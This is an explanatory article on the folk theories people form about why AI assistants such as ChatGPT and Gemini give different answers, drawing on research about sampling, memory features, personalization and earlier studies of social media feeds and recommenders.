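# What users believe about why AI assistants give different answers

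## Folk theories, and what makes an assistant's answers differ

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often give different answers to what looks like the same question. (An assistant is a language model together with the software a company has built around it.) The answer may change when a friend asks, when the same person asks again a week later, or when the question is reworded. Users see the answer but not the reason for it, so they come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. These theories affect how people write their next question and how far they believe the next reply.

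*an ai odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026), a blog post about a software project, describes a case from March 2026 in which ChatGPT gave two people opposite answers. The writer wanted to know whether a program that sends questions to an OpenAI model could tell the model to do more reasoning before it answers. A colleague asked ChatGPT and got a flat no. The writer separately asked ChatGPT "essentially the same question" and got a yes and the name of the interface to use.

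The post suggests that the two of them may have worded the question differently, or had different custom instructions (a settings box where users describe themselves and the kind of answer they want) or past conversations. A footnote adds that randomness in the computation or changes made by the company could also explain the difference. In the comments, one reader held that models fit their answers to a picture of the person asking, while another blamed loose requests and recommended writing full-page "contracts" instead of prompts. In everyday language, these explanations are "it knows me", "you asked it differently", "it's random" and "they changed it". Nobody worked out which was right, and nobody could have from one pair of answers, since several of these things may have differed at once.

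### What counts as a folk theory

The definition of "folk theory" that best suits this subject comes from research on social media. French and Hancock (2017) studied how people understand Facebook's News Feed and Twitter in *What's the Folk Theory*. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) quotes their definition of a folk theory as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system", which guides what the person thinks, believes and does with it. "ChatGPT gave me a worse answer because my question was too short" is a folk theory, rather than just an opinion like "ChatGPT is unreliable", because it names a cause and implies something to do about it.

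The term "folk theory" predates large language models. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) draws on *Concepts and folk theories*, a 2011 review by Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare, and describes folk theories as informal explanatory models that are often partial and tacit. People hold such theories about the common cold alongside the scientific account. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* reports that even preschool children know germs cause illness, yet both adults and children in Hong Kong commonly said that cold air or a drenching in the rain brings on a cold.

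Lin points out that "folk" describes a kind of explanation, whatever the speaker's expertise. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a study of whether the model GPT-4o shows humanlike consistency, contains an example from professional researchers. They ran the same prompts in three accounts and noticed that on any given day the accounts seemed to have different "personalities". They guessed that OpenAI was testing different versions of the model, or of its instructions, on different accounts for a few days at a time, so they collected each round of responses from one account on one day. Their guess was a version of the folk theory "they changed it", and it may well have been true.

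"Mental model" is a broader term, which Gentner (2002) defines in *Mental Models, Psychology of* as a representation of a domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction. The classic account for machines is *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), by the psychologist Donald Norman, who watched people think aloud while doing arithmetic on hand-held calculators. People pressed the CLEAR button several times before a new problem on every type of calculator, although one type needed only two presses to clear everything and the others didn't need clearing between problems at all. They said "you never know", because a press might not register, or the second and third presses might clear something the first had missed. Users of the stack calculator also pressed ENTER more often than they needed to, and one of them called the extra press "just a superstition" that felt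 more comfortable.

Norman did not think this was stupid, because an extra press takes almost no effort and one rule for every calculator saves people from remembering how each one works. (A user who opens a fresh chat before every question, on every assistant, does much the same thing.) Norman concluded from these and other observations that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that they have only a limited ability to "run" a model in their heads to predict what a machine will do next. A model does not have to be accurate as long as it gives a workable result.

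Gentner says folk theories and mental models overlap, but folk theories usually cover a whole domain, such as biology, while mental models cover something more specific. Research on apps has narrowed "folk theory" to mean an explanation of a single system. For an assistant, then, the mental model is a person's internal picture of the product, which they use to predict what it will do, and folk theories are the part of that picture that explains why. The picture need not be consistent. Gentner describes learners who explained a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle disappearing in another, unrelated way. Similarly, someone could blame wording for one odd answer and stored memories for the next.

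Alvarado and colleagues avoided the term "mental model" for YouTube because judging a model's accuracy requires a correct account to compare it with, and YouTube has not published a full one. For AI assistants, this comparison is only partly possible, since their general workings are well documented but the exact instructions and settings of a given product often are not.

Ordinary conversation seems to help people form such beliefs. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work "Theory of Machine". It argues that these beliefs form quickly with chatbots because people can ask, listen and adjust their expectations as they would with another person.

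### How researchers find out what people believe

Studies of folk theories report the researcher's reconstruction of a user's belief. Norman distinguished the system itself, t; an accurate account of it, C(t); the user's mental model of it, M(t); and the researcher's account of that mental model, C(M(t)). Every method of studying folk theories produces the researcher's account, and each distorts the user's mental model in its own way.

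Researchers usually start with interviews. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, gave 20 people two tasks with Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. They had to find out the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out, talking aloud as they worked. They then answered questions such as why Copilot had included particular information. The great advantage of interviews is that researchers can ask follow-up questions. Participants widely agreed that Copilot chose its results by popularity, and a tick-box questionnaire would have recorded just that, but further questioning revealed that they meant quite different things by popularity, from search ranking to the number of clicks to how close a café was.

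But a follow-up question can also suggest a theory to the participant. One participant thought the answer would depend on the questions, "how I formulate them maybe". The interviewer asked whether the same question put differently would get a different answer, and the participant said, "Yeah, maybe." The transcript doesn't show whether the participant believed this before the interview or arrived at it during the conversation. The study also can't show how common a belief is, because its 20 participants all came from one university, 17 were women, and their average age was 25. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge the skew in age and gender.

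For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 participants each took a hotel booking almost to completion with ChatGPT and again with Gemini, then drew a diagram of where their data had gone. To draw the diagram, they had to decide things that people can skip when talking, such as whether the hotel company gets the data from the chatbot or from Google. They also had to draw boxes and arrows that they may never have had in mind. The study could not have revealed much about why answers differ, because the researchers deliberately removed the differences. Pilot participants typed their own prompts and kept getting inconsistent responses, so everyone in the main study used supplied prompts in a shared account with a fake profile.

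In a focus group people explain things to each other, which shows how others respond to an explanation but not what each member would have said alone. The moderator also influences the discussion more than it seems. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) describes seven sessions that each began with an introduction to humanlikeness in machines. The introduction gave everybody a shared vocabulary, but it also means that their talk of humanlike chatbots wasn't spontaneous. The first group, which mixed job roles, drifted from direct experience to topics like regulation outside the United States, and the researchers limited each later session to a single role.

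Surveys can measure how widespread a belief is if the sample resembles the population. French and Hancock asked 3,375 people for metaphors for the two feeds. With 1,547 more people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together, and they repeated the analysis with another 1,597. They found four folk theories. This method can show that a pattern holds in a second sample, but it can't show how any one person reasoned from a puzzling screen to a metaphor, and the researchers decide what to call each group of answers.

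People who post online do so unprompted and in their own words. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Different answers for same prompt*, one reply mentions pattern prediction, memory, custom instructions and whether the user had started a new conversation. But people who post are unlikely to be typical users, and readers of the thread can't see their accounts. Chat logs, by contrast, can show that somebody reworded a question three times and what answer came back each time, but not what they thought the rewording would do.

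So the methods work better together. Gentner warns that people often can't put all they know into words, and describes Willett Kempton's study of home heating, which shows a way to deal with this. In interviews, some people treated the thermostat like a gas pedal, where a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others correctly understood it as a target temperature. Kempton then looked at thermostat records from households. Some families changed the setting twice a day and others moved it up and down constantly, as the two theories would predict. Seymour and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they saved the Copilot chats and compared them with what participants had said.

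### How an assistant produces an answer

To judge the explanations people give, one needs a rough idea of what happens between question and answer. The outline below follows Lin's account.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts well, across an enormous body of text, which piece of text comes next. Further training shifts those predictions towards answers that human raters prefer. Then the company freezes the weights, and nothing a user types alters them during ordinary use. (The company may keep chats and use them to train a later model.)

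When someone sends a question, the software around the model puts together a context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer. The model has only this context and its weights to work from. The question may be a small part of the context. The system prompt, which contains the company's instructions about tone, rules and tools, comes before the question. The software may also add the user's custom instructions, stored facts about the user, the conversation so far and web search results.

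The model uses this context to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one piece, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the calculation for the next. It normally picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling.

This example uses the blog post's question of whether a program can request more reasoning from the model. It assumes that only three words could begin the answer, and its numbers are invented.

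| Next word | Probability | At half the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 65.8% |
| No | 30% | 23.7% |
| Possibly | 20% | 10.5% |

Two people with identical contexts each get a separate draw. The chance that both get the same word is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they would begin differently 62% of the time, with no difference at all in who they are or what they typed. The first word also matters for the rest. Once "No" is part of the context, the likely continuations are reasons why the thing is impossible, and after "Yes" they are instructions for doing it. (Many assistants now generate a long stretch of working before the visible answer, and the same lottery runs all the way through that.)

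The last column shows the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, which favours the most likely word and raises the chance of a match to 50%. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely word. Even this does not guarantee identical answers, according to *an ai odyssey part 2 prompting peril*, because when two words are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which one is picked.

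Small chances of a difference at each step add up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, they would stay identical for 300 steps only about 5% of the time. Most of these differences would be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. Different wording is therefore weak evidence of a different answer, and people comparing screens with a friend have to decide whether the answers differ in substance or only in wording.

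### Where the differences come in

The first thing that affects an answer is which assistant the user chooses. Different companies' assistants have different weights, system prompts and tools. Two products that share a model can also answer differently, because the software around the model gives it different context. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when Seymour and colleagues studied it, but it based its answers on Bing search results.

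The wording of a question is part of the context, so it can affect the answer. "Can I do this?" and "It's impossible to do this, isn't it?" are different text, and the second might change the 50/30/20 split in the toy example to 25/60/15. Researchers use the term "phrasing sensitivity" for cases where wording, order or format changes the answer to the same question.

Information about the user enters at the same point, and the resulting change in the answer is personalization. The word "memory" causes confusion here because it can mean three things, which Lin separates: what training left in the weights, what is in the current context, and what the product stores elsewhere and inserts later, which is product memory. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes two forms of product memory, "saved memories", which users have asked ChatGPT to keep, and "chat history", which draws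 on past conversations. It says that users can switch either off. Willison (2025) noted in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that chat history was only for paying users when it arrived in April 2025. For a while, two friends could have got different contexts because only one of them had a subscription.

A product can also personalize answers without storing anything about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) starts from the observation that language models infer things about users, such as their demographics. When the inference comes from the wording of the message alone, this is implicit personalization. It makes "it knows me" and "you asked it differently" hard to tell apart as explanations, because rephrasing a message may also change what it reveals about its writer.

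Chance enters at the draw, after the model has calculated the probabilities, and users can easily mistake its effects for something else. Suppose a user gets "No", rewords the question and tries again. In the toy example, the second try has a 50% chance of "Yes" even if the rewording changed nothing. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people analysing data with an assistant, describes how a revised prompt can happen to bring a better result, which seems to confirm the user's guess about prompting. Over time, this can lead to unreliable folk theories.

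A company can change any step without telling users. It may replace the weights, edit the system prompt, adjust the temperature, alter what the memory feature inserts, or send some questions to a different model. Search results can also change an answer over time, because the web pages themselves change. Several of Seymour and colleagues' participants accounted for this, expecting a repeated question to get the same answer later as long as Copilot's sources stayed the same.

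Users can check only some of the things that make answers differ. They can reread their own wording and look through their saved memories. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), real users put set questions to their own accounts. They opened their list of saved memories and started a new chat for each question, so that earlier questions would not be in the context. Users can't see the random sampling behind an answer, and they have no similar page for checking whether the system prompt has changed since last week.

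## What people came to believe about feeds, recommendations and voice assistants

Research on folk theories of algorithms began largely with Facebook's News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Software, which users and researchers call "the algorithm", picks some friends' posts to show and hides many others. Eslami (2014) and three co-authors describe an informal survey in which almost no Facebook users knew this. A professor of medicine asked, "Why in the world would they do that?" Even some graduate students in computer science didn't know.

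Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, reported a fuller study, which ran from April to November 2013 according to Social Science Space. They interviewed 40 Facebook users from in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to make the group roughly resemble the US population. They asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story that all her friends could see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would, and did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They blamed missed posts on scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough.

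The researchers had built a program, FeedVis, that listed every recent post by a participant's friends in one column and the posts that had reached the participant's feed in another. The comparison contradicted some participants' explanations for the missing posts. Seven people had assumed that certain friends didn't post. One thought a friend had closed her account because of family troubles. Another had never seen anything from a particular friend and said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". These people had explained what they saw in terms of their friends because they didn't know that the feed was filtered.

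Of the 15 who did know, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends post, so something must be choosing. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned the statistics Facebook gives page managers on how many people each post reaches. Years of membership made no noticeable difference to whether people knew. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people have to actively engage with a feed, rather than just read it, to work out for themselves that it has a filter. But the study had 40 participants and no experiment, so suspecting a filter could instead have led people to engage more, since someone who already suspects one has more reason to look through the settings.

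Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by switching to the "Most Recent" view or thinking twice before clicking "like". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, but one had quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

Rader and Gray (2015) surveyed 464 people and found that 75% didn't think they saw everything their friends posted, as Bucher reports in *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016). Only 8% thought they did. This doesn't contradict the finding that most people were unaware, because someone can know that they miss posts and still blame their own scrolling, as the 25 unaware participants in Illinois did.

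Rader and Gray also sorted what people believed into six groups, which Alvarado and colleagues summarize:

- **Passive consumption:** there is no algorithmic selection at all.
- **Producer privacy:** posts are missing because friends have limited who can see them.
- **Consumer preferences:** the feed doesn't show people what they prefer unless they step in.
- **Missed posts:** the feed is to blame for particular posts that never arrived.
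- **Violating expectations:** something odd is going on, to judge by the patterns in the feed.
- **Speculating about the algorithm:** a program filters the posts.

Even people who know that an algorithm filters their feed may not feel that they understand it. In Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, around half of US adults who use Facebook say they don't understand why some posts appear and others don't.

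### Theories about how the filter works

Eslami and colleagues saved participants' guesses about the filter for a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which lists ten folk theories. The researchers interviewed 40 users before, during and after showing them other versions of their feeds. Some users got an interface with "seams", meaning visible hints about what the algorithm was doing. According to Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, the seams helped people come up with several theories and compare them. (Their own experiment suggests that explanations can also unsettle people who already have a working theory.)

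According to some of the ten theories, the feed favours the friends and kinds of post a user engages with. According to others, Facebook tries to balance different types of friends or content. One theory was that posts are selected at random. This summary comes from *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), a study of what happens when people expect an algorithm that hasn't been introduced yet.

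In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its newest-first timeline with one ordered by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito and colleagues collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days, classified 10,050 of them by hand, and used those to train software to classify the rest. About 23% of the hand-classified tweets expressed a theory about what the algorithm would do.

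Under a third of these theories named a criterion for choosing tweets: popularity, relevance to the user, or whatever Twitter wanted people to see. The others treated the algorithm as an unnamed force, the opposite of chronological order, or a copy of another platform. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. DeVito and colleagues had to widen the definition of a folk theory to include opinions about consequences, because a tweet like "Algorithms ruin everything" doesn't explain how a timeline works. Under the narrower definition, which requires a theory to name a cause, most of these tweets express only an attitude.

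Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" covers how people think about "what algorithms are, what they should be, how they function", and what this thinking leads them to do. Bucher was less interested in whether people had the mechanism right. From October 2014 to June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm" with words like "weird" or "creepy" and contacted 47 of the people who had posted, 25 of whom answered by email. The sample can't show how common their beliefs are, because people who tweet about an algorithm already know it exists. It does show what set them thinking, which was usually the feed doing something wrong or uncanny.

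One of the 25, an independent musician called Michael in the article, said he had "no clue what the actual algorithm is". But he was sure that a post sinks unless it attracts likes and comments within about ten minutes, so he chose which evenings to post and how to word his posts with that in mind. He announced his new album this way and got 35 plays and no downloads. Another participant deliberately liked and commented on friends' posts so that more people would see them.

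Bucher argues that when users act on their beliefs about an algorithm, they end up changing it, because the software learns from what they do. The interviews support the claim that beliefs change behaviour. Bucher didn't measure whether that behaviour changes the algorithm, although it plausibly does in any system that learns from clicks.

### Recommendations, and the feeling that the feed knows you

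YouTube can recommend videos from channels and people the user has never heard of. Alvarado and colleagues report that Google's engineers described the system in 2016 as two neural networks. One picks candidate videos based on the person's watch history, searches and demographics, and the other ranks them. YouTube has not said whether the system still works this way.

Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. The participants watched videos but didn't upload any, and had no training in computing. They generally knew that YouTube recommends videos by algorithm but had only a limited grasp of how. Their explanations for the recommendations fell into four groups: their own previous actions, social media, the recommender system and company policy. Alvarado and colleagues say earlier research on such beliefs had not explored the company's role.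 That role matters for assistants too, since a user who blames company policy for a strange recommendation could also explain an assistant's different answers by saying the company changed it.

Alvarado and colleagues summarize a study by Siles and colleagues in which Spotify users described their recommendations in two main ways. Some pictured a social being that watches them and makes suggestions, and others pictured a machine that they train. Both theories treat the user's own behaviour as the cause of the recommendations, but people who feel watched may want to hide, while people who think they are training a machine will want to give it better examples.

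TikTok's "For You" page encourages viewers to think the feed knows them. In a Penn State interview, the researcher Cotter says that TikTok relies less on the accounts people follow than on what its software infers about them, and that swiping through videos makes those inferences easier. Cotter's colleague De adds that the feed is accurate but unpredictable, which makes it very hard to control deliberately.

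Some users deliberately try to influence what their feeds show them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Besides pressing "Not interested", these users skipped disliked posts quickly so that the platform would register the skip, or opened posts to get more like them. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", because the platform treats a skip or a click as natural behaviour when the user means it as an instruction.

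People who feel that a platform knows them can come to suspect that it is listening to them. One of Bucher's participants, Jessa, was sleeping on an air mattress in a sublet New York flat, and she and her boyfriend often talked about getting a real one. One morning Facebook showed her an advertisement for air mattresses. Her phone might have overheard them, but her boyfriend had also been looking at mattresses on Amazon, and Bucher allows that the advertisement may have been a coincidence. A single advertisement isn't enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

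*ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which advertisements led some people to wonder whether their devices were eavesdropping, because the advertisements concerned things they had never explicitly shared. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri make this theory more plausible because their microphones have to stay on to catch the wake word, the name or phrase that starts a request. Users know that the device can hear them, but not how much of the audio is kept. Someone who suspects a chat assistant of the same thing may take a lucky guess about their life as proof of a stored record.

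People can also feel that they are in control when they aren't. For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues built a social media feed with control settings and tested it in an interview study and an online study. Some of the controls worked, and others were placebos that arranged the feed at random. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't turn out as they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even when the control was random.

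This makes it hard to judge a folk theory by whether it seems to work. A user who moves a slider and likes the result better has learned very little about what the slider does. The problem is especially common with feeds, because nobody has a correct feed to compare theirs with. An assistant's answer can be easier to check when the question has a right answer, but a friendlier email or a better holiday plan is no easier to judge than a feed.

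### Experience, gossip and the news

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of where folk theories come from. The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. In each interview, they made a card for every factor the participant thought might decide who saw their posts, then asked the participant to arrange the cards into a model of the platform. They then handed over more cards, with factors from earlier studies, and watched whether the model changed.

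Direct experience was the main source of these beliefs, and 89% of participants drew on it. One had noticed that Instagram showed their brother cats and wrestling, and traced the wrestling to a post featuring the wrestler John Cena that the brother had once liked. Another, an exchange student from Singapore, rejected the idea that location mattered because posts by friends in the United States got no priority over posts by friends at home. Some people instead reasoned from the buttons, thinking that if Facebook offers a way to hide certain content, then content must count in the ranking.

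Half of the participants combined their own experience with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments influence the Facebook feed, and came to believe it when a boyfriend, who had got it from a Reddit post, said so. A chain like this can feel like independent confirmation even if everyone in it is repeating the same guess. The participants who relied only on outside information all had below-average web skills, and those who relied only on their own observations all had above-average skills, but these groups are small because the whole sample was 28 people.

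DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of the theories to be malleable, because their holders readily rearranged the cards or admitted to guessing. The 29% with rigid theories tended to be people who trusted their own observations and had inferred a good deal from them.

Researchers call the talk among users "algorithmic gossip". Li and colleagues use the term for the way content creators compare experiences and refine their strategies together. Gossip gives people many more observations than they could make alone. It can also spread mistakes widely, because a creator whose video did well has more reason to post about its hashtags than creators who used the same ones without success.

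News media can give people a theory before they have any experience to base one on, as happened with #RIPTwitter. One of Bucher's participants learned about the Facebook algorithm from a *Washington Post* article and then began watching her feed for signs of it. She saw one when an old school friend she had forgotten was on Facebook liked one of her posts. After reading an article like that, people notice things they would otherwise have scrolled past, and the theory starts to seem as if it came from their own experience.

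Some groups go much further and organize their theorizing. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, followed 43 "core fans" from 12 fan clubs in China for two years, from 2021 to 2023, and also interviewed 15 ordinary members. The core fans work out how a platform ranks songs or topics, test and refine the idea, and turn it into instructions that very large numbers of other fans carry out. (Other users pool their observations to expose harmful algorithms.)

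Platforms have changed their rules in response to fans like these. The Chinese social media platform Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list in December 2020, after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main one. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting plays with the sound off, which K-pop fans had used to lift their idols' rankings. Rule changes like these are better evidence for a folk theory than most users get, since Melon would have had no reason to exclude muted plays if they hadn't counted toward the rankings. Unlike an individual user, the fans had enough people to make an effect visible and a public ranking to see it in.

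### What carries over to chat assistants

People carry beliefs from one system to another. About 5% of the theories in the hand-classified #RIPTwitter tweets were that Twitter's timeline would work just as another platform's did. Eslami and colleagues think the page managers in their study used the statistics on their pages to draw conclusions about the posts on their personal profiles. The Copilot users in Seymour and colleagues' study thought it chose its results by popularity, a belief they may have brought from search engines or social media.

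There is less evidence about ChatGPT. Cohen and colleagues applied Bucher's idea to 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023 and found five broad topics, two of them critical, labelled "Ethics" and "Concerns". These topics show what people discussed publicly soon after the launch, but not how they explained getting different answers to the same question.

The belief that "it knows me" works best for feeds and is the least safe to carry over to AI assistants. For a feed, it is the right first guess, even if the user is wrong about how that happens. A feed starts from items that already exist. The software estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each item, then sorts the items by the result. If two friends open the same video app at the same moment and see different videos, the most likely explanation is what the app has recorded or inferred about each of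 them, because it could have shown them both the same videos. On Facebook the pool of posts differs as well, but that is because the two have different friends, which is also a fact about the user.

Most of the people who knew about Facebook's filter had noticed it just by looking at their own feeds. An assistant, though, writes its answers partly at random, so a difference between two friends' answers is much weaker evidence of personalization than a difference between their feeds. To detect personalization in an assistant, a user would first have to ask the same question several times from one account to see how much the answers vary when nothing about the person has changed.

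The habit of training a feed only partly works with an assistant. Every like or skip on a feed can affect what it shows next, so it makes sense to skip a video on purpose. A correction typed to an assistant can influence the rest of that conversation, but it affects later ones only if a memory feature stores it. Someone who corrects an assistant for a week with memory switched off, expecting it to learn their taste as TikTok did, has to repeat the corrections in each new chat.

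## The belief that the assistant tailors its answers to the user

Someone whose friend gets a different answer from ChatGPT can reasonably suspect that ChatGPT has information about one of them. People who believe this often point to a specific experience. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people from a large public university build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, then asked whether ChatGPT had tailored anything to them without being asked to. Thirteen said it had. One woman, who had used ChatGPT to revise her CV, didn't have to change the skills it put on her website. "So it knows a lot about my professional skills," she said. One man was pleased that "it already knew what my background was".

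Some participants did not welcome this. One said she would get "really annoyed" if ChatGPT kept bringing up something specific she had once asked for help with. Another was happy for it to remember her code but not details about her life, and said, "I want it to feel like a machine".

### Why the belief is plausible

The companies encourage this belief. Around February 2026, OpenAI's help page told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs and memory. OpenAI's documentation also says that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask", and nearly all memories are saved this way. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their records under European data-protection law and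 donated them. Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "store". The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share may be a little higher. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* similarly found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

Users may want an assistant to remember details it saves automatically. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial AI agents store about people, acknowledges that users may share personal details because they want tailored answers, even if they never say "remember this". They may also share them just to get one task done, and the logs can't show which reason applied.

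The saved memories are often personal. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries. By their count, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% included information about the user's state of mind. One example records that a user fears failure, especially in big career decisions. The researchers also judged that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. So people who think ChatGPT keeps notes on them are right, and the notes are mostly accurate.

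An assistant can also use such notes without mentioning them. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), the system prompt instructed the model to tailor its replies to a summary of past conversations without mentioning the summary. An answer that doesn't begin with a phrase like "As you told me last week" may therefore still be tailored to the user.

Some people expect the assistant to have information about them that they never gave it. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to draw where their hotel-booking data went, some pictured the chatbot as a representative of its parent company. Someone who thinks of Gemini as Google could expect it to have whatever information Google has, and in 2025 Gemini did have a feature that drew on a user's search history. Participants were more wary of Gemini with Google's own add-ons than of ChatGPT with add-ons from other companies, although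 people usually trust a company's own services more than outsiders'. They also had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT setup, which may be why it worried them less.

### What users think the assistant remembers

People who believe that an assistant remembers them can have very different ideas of what that means. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, here means looking up stored text and adding it to the context.) They found that users understood memory in four different ways.

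Many participants thought memory lasted for only one chat. One said it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". This is accurate for an assistant with no memory feature, or with the feature switched off. The belief also led some users to open a new chat to "reset" the model when it got stuck on a flawed instruction, which works because the instruction stays in the old chat. But if memory is on, the software can insert saved memories into the new chat. A user who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion on a business plan may get one that still takes into account what they said about the plan last month.

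Others thought memory was part of the training data. One participant wondered whether the company was taking old chats, relabelling them and putting them "into its model for training". This confuses the memory feature with the training of later models, for which the company may use chats. The difference matters because a user can delete a saved memory but can't remove a single conversation from a trained model. Some of these participants also feared that one person's secrets could turn up in a stranger's answers, which could happen if chats went straight into the model.

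A third group, often people with some technical background, thought the assistant actively processes what users tell it. One participant said it makes "its own summary of the input". Another guessed it picks out the points worth remembering and puts them in a separate "memory". This guess is very close to what Dash and colleagues found in the donated records, where ChatGPT called a tool named "bio" whenever it stored an entry. A participant who described memory as "the stacking of text content" was also right, but about how the context grows within a single conversation.

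Other participants had no picture of how the memory function worked. One said, "I don't know how it works," and another wasn't sure there was one. Even a participant who did AI research had never used it.

Eighteen young volunteers can't show how common each picture is, but in 2025 many users didn't know the feature existed. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that 68% of the ChatGPT users it asked in the United States hadn't known about the page of saved memories, which it calls a memory bank. Among those who had memories saved there, 55% hadn't known about it. Among Gemini users, 67% didn't know that Gemini could use their search history to personalize answers. In Entezami and Endres's more recent study, 15 of the 20 participants knew that information could pass from one ChatGPT conversation to another, though only 12 knew about features such as Memory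 or Temporary Chat. Awareness may have grown, or the participants, who were at a university, may know more about ChatGPT than most people.

Someone who doesn't know about the memory feature can miss tailoring when it happens. If a saved memory changes their answer, they will look for the cause in their wording or in an update.

### What 800 people got from their own accounts

The largest test with real accounts of whether saved memories change an assistant's answers was a field audit by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues. In April and May 2025, they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants turned personalization on, pasted 13 set questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, for things like films, haircuts,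 restaurants and credit cards. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and moral judgement.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* compares real users' answers with those from repeated stateless calls to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stateless call sends a question straight to the model through the interface programmers use, with no account, memory or earlier conversation. These calls repeatedly gave much the same answer. When recommending companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of stateless answers and 35% of real users' answers, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. The real users' answers were more varied on all nine recommendation questions, by each of three measures. On one medical question with four options, they included all four.

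So people who notice that their friends get different answers are right, and testing only the bare model would underestimate how much the answers differ. But these differences don't show that the answers were tailored to the people who got them. If they were, people with something in common should get similar answers, and race and gender are obvious traits to check.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues preregistered 22 hypotheses about such differences, publicly recording them before analysing the data. To compare men and women on films, for example, they counted how often each film appeared in each group's answers and calculated how far apart the two sets of counts were. They then randomly shuffled the labels "man" and "woman" among the participants 10,000 times, recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance was no bigger than the shuffled ones usually were, gender made no detectable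 difference. This is a good way to deal with randomness in the answers, because random variation affects the shuffled groups as much as the real ones.

They didn't find most of the differences they looked for. Both assistants, unsurprisingly, recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards it suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly higher incomes. Even small differences like these could matter, because US law forbids advertisers to target housing or credit by gender, though it is unclear how that law applies to chatbots. With a few hundred people per group, the null results don't rule out small effects, but they do rule out the idea that an assistant's film list mainly reflects the user's race or gender.

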